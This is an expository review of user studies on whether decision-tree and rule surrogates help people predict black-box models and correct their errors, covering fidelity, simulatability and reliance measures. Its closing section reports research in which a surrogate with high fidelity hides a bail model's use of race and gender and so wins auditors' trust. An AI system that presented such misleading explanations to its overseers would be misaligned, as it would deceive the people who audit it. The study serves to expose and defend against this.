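# User studies of whether decision-tree and rule surrogates help people predict and correct models

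## What surrogate trees and rules are meant to do for people

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a more complex one. People use surrogates to get a readable approximation of a black-box model, one whose inner workings the user does not see or could not follow. For example, a bank's neural network might turn a loan applicant's income, debts and history into "approve" or "refuse" through many thousands of multiplications, which a loan officer could not make sense of by reading them. A surrogate for that network might be a decision tree with five questions, or half a dozen if-then rules, short enough to fit on a page.

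That page is supposed to help the loan officer predict what the network will do with the next applicant, and so have a better chance of spotting the applicants the network gets wrong. Whether it helps real readers do either has to be tested, and much of the evidence people cite comes from experiments that measured something slightly different.

### Building a surrogate from a model's outputs

Building a surrogate does not require access to the model's internals. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) requires only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs and see the outputs. The builder collects cases, runs the model on each, and labels each case with the model's output. An ordinary learning algorithm then fits a tree or a set of rules to those labels. The fitting does not use the real outcomes (for a loan model, who repaid and who defaulted),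 so the surrogate describes the model's behaviour and only indirectly that of the borrowers.

The classic example is Trepan, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that researchers were still extending in 2019. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, wanted a tree that classifies cases the way a trained neural network does. Trepan first runs the network on all the training examples to get their labels. It then starts from a single leaf and grows the tree one split at a time, always at the leaf where there is most agreement with the network still to gain. The score of a leaf *n* is

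reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree. A leaf that receives 40% of the cases and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives only 10% but matches on half of them scores 0.05, so Trepan splits that one first.

Conventional tree-learning has less data to work with at each level, because every split divides the remaining examples. Trepan compensates by generating new cases. It draws a value for each feature from the distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the leaf, and uses the network to label the case. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. A split can test one feature or combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three conditions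 hold". The tree stops growing when each remaining leaf almost certainly contains a single class, or when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

On four data sets (heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two DNA problems), the finished trees gave the same output as the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. That share is the surrogate's fidelity. Comprehensibility was harder to measure, so Craven and Shavlik counted the internal nodes in each tree and the symbols in its splits. They argued from these counts, without testing any readers, that Trepan's trees were as comprehensible as trees learned directly from data.

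### One small tree, written three ways

A decision tree applies a chain of tests that ends in a leaf, which gives the prediction. Suppose the following invented tree is a surrogate for the bank's network.

```
Income at least 40,000?
├─ yes: Debts above 40% of income?
│       ├─ no:  APPROVE
│       └─ yes: At least 5 years in current job?
│               ├─ yes: APPROVE
│               └─ no:  REFUSE
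└─ no:  Missed a payment in the past two years?
        ├─ yes: REFUSE
        └─ no:  Loan above 10,000?
                ├─ no:  APPROVE
                └─ yes: REFUSE
```

The tree has depth three because no applicant goes through more than three tests. Take someone who earns 52,000, has debts worth 45% of that income and started their current job two years ago. Their income is high enough, so the next test is on debts. Their debts exceed 40% of income, so the last test is on time in the job, and two years is less than five. The tree gives "refuse" without using payment history or the size of the loan.

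A rule list expresses the same logic as if-then rules in a fixed order. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits:

1. If income is at least 40,000 and debts are at most 40% of income, approve.
2. Else, if income is at least 40,000 and the applicant has been 5 years or more in the job, approve.
3. Else, if income is at least 40,000, refuse.
4. Else, if the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, refuse.
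5. Else, if the loan is above 10,000, refuse.
6. Else, approve.

The applicant from before falls through the first two rules and stops at rule 3.

In a rule set, also called a decision set, the order does not matter, because each rule stands by itself:

- If income is at least 40,000 and debts are at most 40% of income, approve.
- If income is at least 40,000 and the applicant has been 5 years or more in the job, approve.
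- If income is below 40,000, the applicant missed no payment in the past two years and the loan is at most 10,000, approve.
- Anyone whom no rule covers: refuse.

This version describes one class, approval, as a series of alternatives joined by "or". *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) uses the same form for its models. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines the general case, with rules for any number of classes, a default label for cases that no rule covers, and a tie-breaking procedure for cases that several rules cover. An applicant with a good income, low debts and a long-held job satisfies two of the rules above, but the tie-breaker would matter only if those rules disagreed, and both approve. In the data sets of the 2016 paper, the default or the tie-breaker settled between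 14% and 22% of cases, so a reader who ignores them can miss how a sizeable share of cases is decided.

Trees, lists and sets can all express the same decisions, as Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec point out, but a reader has to do different work to understand each one. Rule 4 of the list looks as if it refuses everybody who missed a payment, but it applies only to people on less than 40,000, because the first three rules have already dealt with everyone else. The rules in the set can't be misread in this way, but the only reason our applicant gets for the refusal is that none of the reasons for approval applied.

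### Four answers to every case

Any test of a surrogate involves four quantities for each case, and many misunderstandings in this literature come from mixing them up. For a loan application, they are the true answer (whether the applicant would repay), the model's output, the surrogate's output (which may differ from the model's), and the person's answer. The person's answer depends on the question. The same person can reasonably answer "refuse" when asked to predict the model's output and "approve" when asked whether the bank should lend.

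| Pair compared | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Model's output and true answer | Accuracy of the model |
| Surrogate's output and model's output | Fidelity |
| Person's prediction and surrogate's output | Whether the person reads the surrogate correctly |
| Person's prediction and model's output | Forward simulation |
| Person's own decision and true answer, where the model is wrong | Error correction |

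A surrogate can be about as accurate as the model it explains without being fully faithful to it, or faithful without being as accurate. In *TREPAN Reloaded*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019) trained a network on loan data and extracted trees from it with Trepan. Network and tree were almost equally accurate, at about 86% each, but agreed with each other on only 92.7% of cases. They therefore made partly different mistakes, and a reader who studied the tree's mistakes would have learned something false about the network's. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports the opposite case, in which a linear surrogate closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs but was less accurate than the network on the actual costs.

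Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output from the inputs and what they are shown of the model. Two tasks measure it, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits the distinction between them to Hase and Bansal (2020). In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, the person works out how a change to the input would affect the output, or which change would alter it. According to the tree, either three more years in the job or reducing debts to 40% of income would change the output for the refused applicant.

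Suppose the network also refuses this applicant, who would in fact have repaid. A loan officer who has read the tree correctly predicts the refusal, and so succeeds at forward simulation. If the officer then turns the applicant down, the bank loses a good customer. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overtrust, and here it occurs even though the officer predicted the output correctly. If instead the network approves the applicant and only the tree refuses, an officer who reads the tree correctly will mispredict the network.

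### Why predicting a model is not the same as catching its errors

The case for surrogates is that a short, visible model lets people predict the system, and that people who can predict the system will notice when it is wrong. The first claim is plausible and easy to test. For the second to hold, people also need some knowledge of the right answer that does not come from the model. For example, a tree might show that a network refuses loans to people with heavy debts and a new job, but not whether a particular applicant would repay.

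The central claim of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. For example, if an AI system highlights a path through a maze, anyone can trace it to see whether it hits a wall. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which gives the person nothing to check the answer against. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed such checking, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, no explanation clearly produced that gain. Fok and Weld class most of those explanations as feature importances, image maps or written rationales, so the argument applies to surrogate trees only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close.

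Understanding a model could even make people less likely to correct it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did not predict the direction of the effect, reasoning that someone who understands a model may be better equipped to correct it but may also follow it more readily because its workings make sense. Their experiments had 3,800 participants in all, and the main design tested both prediction and correction in the same people. Participants guessed what a model would predict for the price of a New York apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The model was a linear regression, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. People who saw a regression with only two features predicted it best. In the first experiment, however, those who saw the coefficients were *less* likely to correct the model's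 large errors on unusual apartments. These results from linear models do not settle what would happen with a tree, but they show that better prediction can come without better correction.

A reader who brings outside knowledge to a tree may still notice a rule that makes no sense, and so catch a fault that looking at single cases would not reveal. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest (a model that combines many trees) for diabetes risk. The tree rated certain older patients with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical link, but guessed that patients with those diagnoses had seen a doctor recently and may have received advice that lowered their risk. The tree helped the physician find a flaw in the model's general logic, which is different from overruling the model on an individual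 patient, and the example involves only one physician and no comparison group. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to individual decisions and allow that explanations may be useful for debugging.

### The deployed model or a copy of it

A small decision tree shown to a user may be the system itself or a surrogate for a larger model that makes the actual decisions. If a bank decides loans with the tree and shows it to its staff, the tree is a transparent model, meaning that users can see its inner workings, and anyone who reads it correctly will predict the system correctly. With a surrogate, even a careful reader will mispredict the system wherever the tree's output differs from the larger model's.

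Many experiments show people the deployed model itself, and their results are then used to support surrogates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the regression that produced the predictions. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec had people answer questions about rule sets and rule lists learned directly from data, and found that they did better with the sets. A year later, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) cited that paper for the drawbacks of rule lists when they chose a format for surrogates in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*. The inference is reasonable for readability, since an "else" is just as awkward to read whether the labels came from the data or from a model. Bastani and colleagues later saw readers struggle in the same way with a surrogate rule list. But experiments on the model itself can't show how well the reader of a surrogate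 knows the system behind the rules.

Even experiments on real surrogates often test only whether people can read them. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, fitted three kinds of rules to the outputs of a five-layer neural network for diagnosing depression and asked 33 participants questions about the rules. With the best format, participants answered 94.5% of the questions correctly. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the rules on the screen, so the figure shows that people could read the rules, but not how often they would have been right about the network.

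Bastani and colleagues also marked their 46 graduate students' answers against the surrogate, but then separately worked out what the random forest itself would have answered. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions they could check. A rival rule list's answers matched on three, so a student who got the remaining question "right" according to the list had learned something untrue about the forest.

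More recently, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, used separate symbols for the AI's output, the surrogate's output and the user's answer. They trained small neural networks to classify mushrooms and wines and showed people a surrogate tree, a linear surrogate or a mixture of both. In their main study, 340 participants did forward and counterfactual simulation. Neither task requires participants to judge whether the network is right. The 24 students in the preliminary study could hardly have done so, because the screen replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep prior knowledge out. That precaution is sensible for measuring prediction, but it also prevents people from using the knowledge they would need to notice a mistake.

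## Choosing the tasks and measures

Researchers studying a surrogate can ask people what the model does, or ask them to decide cases with the model's help. Questions about the model are easy to mark because researchers can run the model to get the answer. Deciding cases is closer to what a bank, for example, wants from its loan officers, but researchers need the true answer for each case to mark the decisions. To test whether people correct the model's errors, they also need enough cases that the model gets wrong.

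### Questions about the model

A high score in forward simulation shows that people can predict the model's outputs on cases like those in the test, but they may not have learned to do this from the tree. If the model is right on 80% of the cases, a participant who gives the true answers will also score 80%. A comparison group that answers the same questions without the tree shows how well people predict the model from prior knowledge alone. The researcher can also choose equal numbers of cases on which the model is right and wrong, so that a participant who gives the true answers scores 50%, which is no better than guessing when there are two possible outputs.

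People can also predict a model well while misunderstanding how it works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked participants to predict the model's outputs and describe its rule. Of the 23 people who got at least 80% of the predictions right, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. This part of the study was exploratory, and the rule concerned local peaks and troughs in the data, so the figures may not carry over to trees. Readers can look up the rule while a tree is on the screen, but they need to have understood it once the tree is removed.

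Verification is a less demanding task, in which people see an output and say whether it fits the explanation. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) told participants that a machine learning system had worked out which foods or medicines suited various aliens. Participants read a rule set, some facts about one alien and a recommendation, then said whether the alien would be satisfied with it. They had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to answer from the rules. The researchers also timed each answer and asked participants to rate how easy the explanation was to use. Timing is useful when almost everyone answers correctly, because one format may still take twice as long to read as another.

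The aliens' rules were correct by definition, but a bank's rules can be wrong, so the output "refuse" can follow from the tree and still be wrong about the applicant. If a loan officer finds that the network's output does not follow from the tree, the tree has most likely failed to copy the network for that applicant, and the network may still be right.

Counterfactual simulation tasks vary in difficulty. Lage and colleagues described a change to the alien's situation and asked whether it affected the answer, which people can get right half the time by guessing. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people a randomly chosen variation on a case and asked them to predict the model's output for it. Rawshan and colleagues had people find a change that would produce a different output, which is close to what a refused applicant wants to know. When the explanation is a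 surrogate, the researcher should mark the answer by running the changed case through the black-box model, because a surrogate tree may put the limit for debts at 40% of income when the model's output changes at 36%.

### Whether predictions and ratings can stand in for decisions

Many studies only ask people questions about the model or how much they trust it, and assume that better decisions will follow. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption. Participants saw pictures of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI explained half of its judgments with four pictures of similar plates, and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

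In one experiment, 183 people did forward simulation, in which they saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made their own decisions about the plates. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| | Forward simulation | Own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Pictures (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
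| Explanation that most people preferred | Pictures (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Accuracy where the AI made a mistake | Pictures 40%, lists 41% | Pictures 63%, lists 48% |

People making their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but were worse at rejecting wrong recommendations when they used them. The forward simulation scores gave no sign of this. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can skip it and accept the recommendation when they only have to decide. In a small follow-up, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them study the explanations more closely. Eight of them preferred the pictures, as people had in forward simulation.

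The evidence against ratings is stronger here than the evidence against forward simulation. The ratings reversed from one task to the other, while the explanations tied on forward simulation but differed in the decisions people made with them. That difference also depends on about three wrong recommendations per person for each kind of explanation, though Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. An ingredient list is not a decision tree, so the study doesn't show how a tree would have done. The result is still a good reason not to infer better decisions from a forward simulation score.

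The overall accuracy of people's own decisions would not have shown the difference either. It was 46% without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations, and it was about the same for both kinds of explanation. The difference appeared only when Buçinca and colleagues separated the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

### Measures for numerical answers

Some models output a number, such as a price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used several measures for this situation in their apartment-price experiments. Let m be the model's prediction, u_m the person's guess at that prediction, and u_a the person's own estimate of the true value after seeing m. Then

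simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

Low simulation error means the person can predict the model's output, and low deviation means the person's final answer is close to that output.

When a study uses a surrogate, the researcher must also consider the surrogate's output, s. Simulation error is at most |m − s| + |s − u_m|, the surrogate's error in copying the model plus the person's error in reading the surrogate. If people predict the model badly, the researcher can calculate both terms to see whether to repair the tree or present it better.

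Deviation does not show whether the model changed anyone's mind. Suppose that a model prices a flat at 900,000 and two people both settle on 880,000. Their deviation is the same, 20,000, but one of them first thought of 500,000 and the other of 870,000. To capture the difference, the researcher asks for an estimate u_1 before people see the prediction and another, u_2, afterwards:

weight of advice = |u_2 − u_1| / |m − u_1|

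The value is 0 for someone who keeps their initial estimate, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway to the model's prediction and 1 for someone who adopts the prediction. In the example, the value is 0.95 for the person who started at 500,000 and 0.33 for the other.

The formula is undefined when u_1 = m, because the denominator is zero, and it can give very large weights when u_1 is close to m. For example, a person who starts 1,000 away from the prediction and moves by 5,000 gets a weight of 5. A study plan should state in advance how researchers will handle such cases. The formula also uses absolute values, so people who move *away* from the model's prediction get a positive weight. If the model predicts 900,000, someone who goes from 700,000 to 600,000 has a weight of 0.5, the same as someone who goes to 800,000. Researchers still have few alternatives. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance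 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compares weight of advice with two other common measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, and finds that only weight of advice extends to numerical estimates.

Deviation and weight of advice don't involve the true value, so they can't show whether moving towards the model was a good idea. The person's error is |a − u_a|, where a is the true value. Suppose the model predicts 900,000 for a flat worth 750,000. Answers of 750,000 and 1,050,000 both deviate from the model by 150,000, but the first is correct and the second is twice as far off as the model. To support a claim about error correction, a study therefore needs to measure |a − u_a| as well as the deviation.

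### Measures for yes-or-no decisions

For a model that outputs a class, such as "approve" or "refuse", two rates do most of the work. Let h be the share of the model's right outputs that people accept, and k the share of its wrong outputs that they override. The rate of overtrust is 1 − k. If the model is right on a share p of the cases and there are only two possible answers, then

accuracy of the final decisions = p × h + (1 − p) × k

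With three or more classes, a person can replace a wrong output with another wrong answer, so only overrides that give the right answer should count towards k.

In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no cases, the model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. One group sees only the model's outputs, and another also sees a surrogate tree.

| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
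| Wrong outputs overridden | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct final decisions | 76 of 100 (76%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Outputs accepted, right or wrong | 80 of 100 (80%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |

With the tree, accuracy rises by four points, but people catch half as many of the model's mistakes. They gain eight correct decisions by accepting more right outputs and lose four by accepting more wrong ones. The more accurate the model, the larger the drop in error correction that a small rise in accepted right outputs can offset. If the model is right 95% of the time, accepting one percentage point more of its right outputs makes up for correcting 19 points fewer of its wrong ones. The group with the tree also does no better than the model alone, because accepting every output would also have given 80% accuracy.

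The rate of agreement with the model is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and that people follow 66.7% of the time. The people's accuracy could range from 33.3%, if they override only right answers, to 100%, if they override only wrong ones.

In the invented test, the tree may have made people worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or just more willing to accept everything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates these possibilities with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people detect something from how readily they say yes. The usual index of detection is d′ = z(h) − z(1 − k), where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. It is 0.78 without the tree and 0.80 with it, so on this index people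 with the tree told right from wrong about as well as people without it, but accepted more of both. The difference between the two acceptance rates fell from 25 points to 15, but this difference has to shrink as both rates approach 100%. Because d′ corrects for this only by assuming normal curves, a study should also report the raw rates.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in a preregistered experiment with 240 people. Each participant judged whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical specifications, a written explanation, or both.

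Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest. People accepted right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong advice barely changed, from about 12 percentage points to about 13. Accuracy rose because the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so almost anything that made them agree with it more often would have helped.

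The separate verdicts had their effect when the one based on photographs agreed with the one based on specifications. In those cases, participants overrode only 25% of the AI's wrong advice when they saw the verdicts, against 37.5% when they didn't. They seem to have taken the agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was no more accurate in those cases. None of the displays was a tree or a rule set, but a surrogate tree that gives the same output as the network could reassure people in a similar way, even though it was trained to match the network.

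Judging participants by their override rates can also be unfair. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by whether the AI was right on each case. If a model is usually better than the person, accepting its output is a sensible policy, even when that output is wrong. This is a good objection to calling an individual loan officer careless for accepting a wrong output. It matters less for a claim that a tree helps people find mistakes, because that claim is about the cases the model gets wrong.

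The researcher also has to know which cases the model gets wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an imperfect AI. Judged by the labels in the public data set, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again and put 23 of the 50 in a borderline category. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI had learned from the same data set's labels, so a student who repeated one of its mistakes could be marked correct. The new grades are also open to dispute, because the three graders often disagreed at first. Researchers who plan to test error correction should have the supposed model errors checked before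 using them.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

Someone who accepts a model's output may have followed the model or reached the same answer alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when their answers differ. To measure this, researchers need the person's own answer before showing them the AI's.

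*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when a person's first answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the AI's. A person who starts out wrong can switch to the AI's right answer or stay wrong, and the share who switch is called relative AI reliance. A person who starts out right can keep that answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and the share who keep it is called relative self-reliance.

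These two shares leave out every case where the person and the model start with the same answer, which is a serious gap when studying surrogates. A loan officer might at first agree with a mistaken refusal, then see in the tree that the refusal depends on an absurd rule, and change to "approve". The tree has worked as intended, but neither share includes the correction. Because k does include it, a study that collects first answers should still report k for all of the model's errors.

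Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's recommendation. If loan officers at the bank will see the network's output straight away, a study that makes them decide first may overstate how many errors they would catch at work.

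Even so, most recent studies have participants give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In 20 papers, participants answered before seeing the advice, and in four, at least one experiment showed the advice from the start. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 papers, followed by over-reliance in 13, relative AI reliance in ten and relative self-reliance in nine. They excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these counts describe the more careful part of the field.

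The papers define "over-reliance" in different ways. Ten follow a traditional definition, under which people over-rely whenever they end up with the model's wrong answer, even if they had it to begin with. Another ten count only people who started with the right answer and switched to the model's wrong one. The remaining two use a scheme in which "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one. "Appropriate reliance" can also mislead, since Mishra and colleagues use it for the share of final decisions that are correct, which is accuracy. Before comparing two percentages, a reader has to find out which cases each paper counted and what it divided by. It is also better not to copy formulas from the review's appendix, which inverts the one for weight of advice.

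### Matching the claim to the measure

Each claim about a surrogate needs its own task and kind of result. A claim that the tree *helps* also needs a comparison group that gets everything except the tree.

| Claim | Task | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the surrogate | Simulation or verification | Their answers match the surrogate's output |
| It helps people predict the model | Forward simulation on new cases | Their predictions are closer to the model's output than those of people without the surrogate |
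| It shows people what would change the output | Counterfactual simulation | The model's output on the changed case is what they said it would be |
| It makes people follow the model more | An answer before and after the advice | Higher weight of advice, or more switching to the model's answer |
| It improves decisions | Final decision with the model's advice | Higher accuracy than without the surrogate; to justify keeping a person involved, higher than the model alone |
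| It helps people catch the model's errors | Final decisions that include cases the model gets wrong | A higher k, without a fall in h large enough to cancel the benefit |
| People trust it or like it | Questionnaire | Higher ratings, which support nothing further |

By these standards, the maker of the tree in the 100-case example could claim better decisions but not better error correction.

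## Checking that the surrogate matches the model

Before recruiting participants, researchers can run the surrogate tree and the model on the same cases and compare the results to find out how often the tree will mislead even a careful reader.

### Measuring fidelity on held-out cases

The comparison needs held-out cases, which the builder did not use to fit the surrogate. A tree with enough leaves can match the model on every training case and still match it poorly on new applicants. Bastani and colleagues therefore measure fidelity, written φ below, on a separate test set.

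A small test set makes the estimate of fidelity, φ, imprecise. With the 174 test patients in the diabetes data, a measured fidelity of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94%.

If one output is rare, a useless tree can have high fidelity. Suppose a model labels 12% of patients as high risk. A tree with a single leaf labeled "low risk" agrees with the model on 88% of patients. For models with two possible outputs, Bastani and colleagues report the F1 score. It combines the share of the tree's "high risk" labels that match the model with the share of the model's "high risk" labels that the tree reproduces, so the single leaf scores zero. Researchers can also calculate fidelity separately for each output, a variant that *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, lists among others. For models that output a number, the usual measures are the mean squared difference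 between the surrogate's output and the model's, and R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

### How fidelity limits prediction

Suppose there are two possible outputs and a reader traces the surrogate correctly with probability s. Suppose also that slips are equally likely whether or not the surrogate matches the model on a case. The reader can then predict the model correctly in two ways. Either the reader traces correctly and the surrogate matches the model, which has probability sφ, or the reader slips on a case where the surrogate is wrong about the model, and the two mistakes cancel out. The second has probability (1 − s)(1 − φ), so

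P(correct prediction) = sφ + (1 − s)(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.90 and s = 0.95, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A clearer layout or more practice could raise it to at most 0.90, the score of a reader who makes no mistakes using the tree. Further improvement would require a more faithful tree or a reader who knows something that is not in the tree.

The score depends on the assumption about slips. If the same reader slipped only on cases where the surrogate matches the model, the score would be 0.85. If all the slips fell on mismatches, it would be 0.95, but only by luck. With three or more outputs, a slip on a mismatch will often produce another wrong output, so the score lies between sφ and the value from the formula.

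### Where the disagreements fall

Average fidelity doesn't show where the surrogate disagrees with the model. Suppose the bank's network decides 1,000 applications and makes 100 errors. The tree disagrees with the network on 100 applications, including 60 of the network's errors.

| | Network right | Network wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agrees with network | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Tree disagrees with network | 40 | 60 | 100 |
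| Fidelity | 95.6% | 40% | 90% |

Fidelity is 90% overall but only 40% on the network's errors, which are the cases a loan officer most needs to know about. On those cases, someone who traces the tree correctly 95% of the time will predict the network's output 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. The tree is right about 920 applicants and the network about 900, so anyone who judges the network by the tree will overestimate the network's accuracy. Fidelity could easily be this uneven in practice, because a small tree can represent only broad patterns and may leave out the exceptions that cause many of a network's mistakes.

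Disagreements can still be useful to someone who sees both outputs. In this example, the network is wrong on 60% of the cases where it disagrees with the surrogate and about 4% of those where they agree, so a mismatch would be a good reason to look at an application again. The researcher needs the true answers to check whether a real model is also wrong more often when it disagrees with its surrogate.

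Fidelity can also differ between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proposes reporting the gap between average fidelity and fidelity in the group where it is lowest. If a tree matches the network on 92% of all applicants but on 78% of those under 25, the gap is 14 percentage points. For single rules, *Unifying VXAI* lists precision, which here means the share of cases covered by a rule where the model gives the rule's output. Precision is especially helpful to readers because they follow one branch at a time. A tree with 90% fidelity may have one leaf that almost always matches the model and another that matches it little more often than a guess would. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging unreliable regions like the second leaf.

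### What a smaller surrogate costs

The broadest recent comparison of surrogates is Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*. They tested 12 methods on 11 simulated tasks and 67 real data sets. In each case, the model to explain was a random forest of 500 trees. Where a method allowed it, they required every leaf to hold at least 10% of the training cases, which limits a tree to nine splits. They then ranked the methods by how closely their outputs matched the forest's. Six methods could handle classification:

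| Method | What it produces | Splits or conditions (simulated tasks) | Agreement with the forest (39 real data sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| inTrees | Rule list taken from the forest's own branches | 5 to 9 | Best average rank |
| CTree | Tree fitted to the forest's outputs, with statistical tests to choose splits | 5 to 9 | Second |
| OC-CART | Ordinary tree fitted to the forest's outputs | 5 to 9 | Third |
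| RuleFit | Weighted rules and linear terms | 5 to 9 | Outside the top three |
| ART | New tree built to use features as the forest does | 2 to 5 | Outside the top three |
| MRT | The forest's most typical tree | 25 to 76 | Outside the top three |

For numerical outputs, a method called SLIM came closest to the forest on 23 of 28 real data sets. Its trees have few splits, but each leaf contains a linear formula that the reader also has to work through, and the number of splits doesn't measure that extra work. Plain linear regression was among the best three methods on 14 of the 28 data sets. In the simulations, it had up to 77 coefficients.

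ART produced the smallest trees for both kinds of output, but on the simulated numerical tasks its outputs were generally further from the forest's. Larger trees weren't always more faithful, though. On one of those tasks, MRT's tree had 671 splits and matched the forest's outputs worse than any other method's. Mairhöfer and colleagues used one size limit throughout, so their results don't show how much fidelity a tree loses when cut from nine splits to four, and researchers have to measure that on their own model.

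A study of additive surrogates, which sum many separate terms, gives a rough idea of how much fidelity is lost when a surrogate is shorter. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. These had a median of 128 terms and a mean R² of 0.976. An analyst's surrogates were about a third as long, with 42 terms, and their mean R² was 0.017 lower, at 0.959. However, the two sets also differed in how they were made, and even 42 terms are too many to take in at a glance.

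High fidelity alone is weak evidence that a surrogate has captured anything particular to the model. On a simulated task of recognising digits from noisy displays, the closest match to a random forest was an ordinary tree trained on the true answers, not the forest's outputs. The two agreed because they had learned from the same data.

### The same outputs from different features

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. On a simulated task where the answer depended on a combination of two features, Mairhöfer and colleagues found that RuleFit matched the forest's outputs best, but its choice of features was not much like the forest's.

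Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still omit the feature the model uses. For example, two features might always have the same value. If the model approves cases where the second is at least zero, and the surrogate approves cases where the first is at least zero, they agree on every case, but the surrogate leaves out the only feature the model uses. Real features are seldom identical, but several permitted features together may come close to revealing a person's race, and a surrogate can use them to copy a biased model without mentioning race.

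Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such surrogates affect people's trust. They had records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail, and asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted the model to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates and to exclude race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, along with three surrogate rule sets for it. The model was itself a set of rules, so they could also show it directly to some participants.

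In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the surrogates and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Race and gender shown | Jail terms and missed court dates shown | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
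| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
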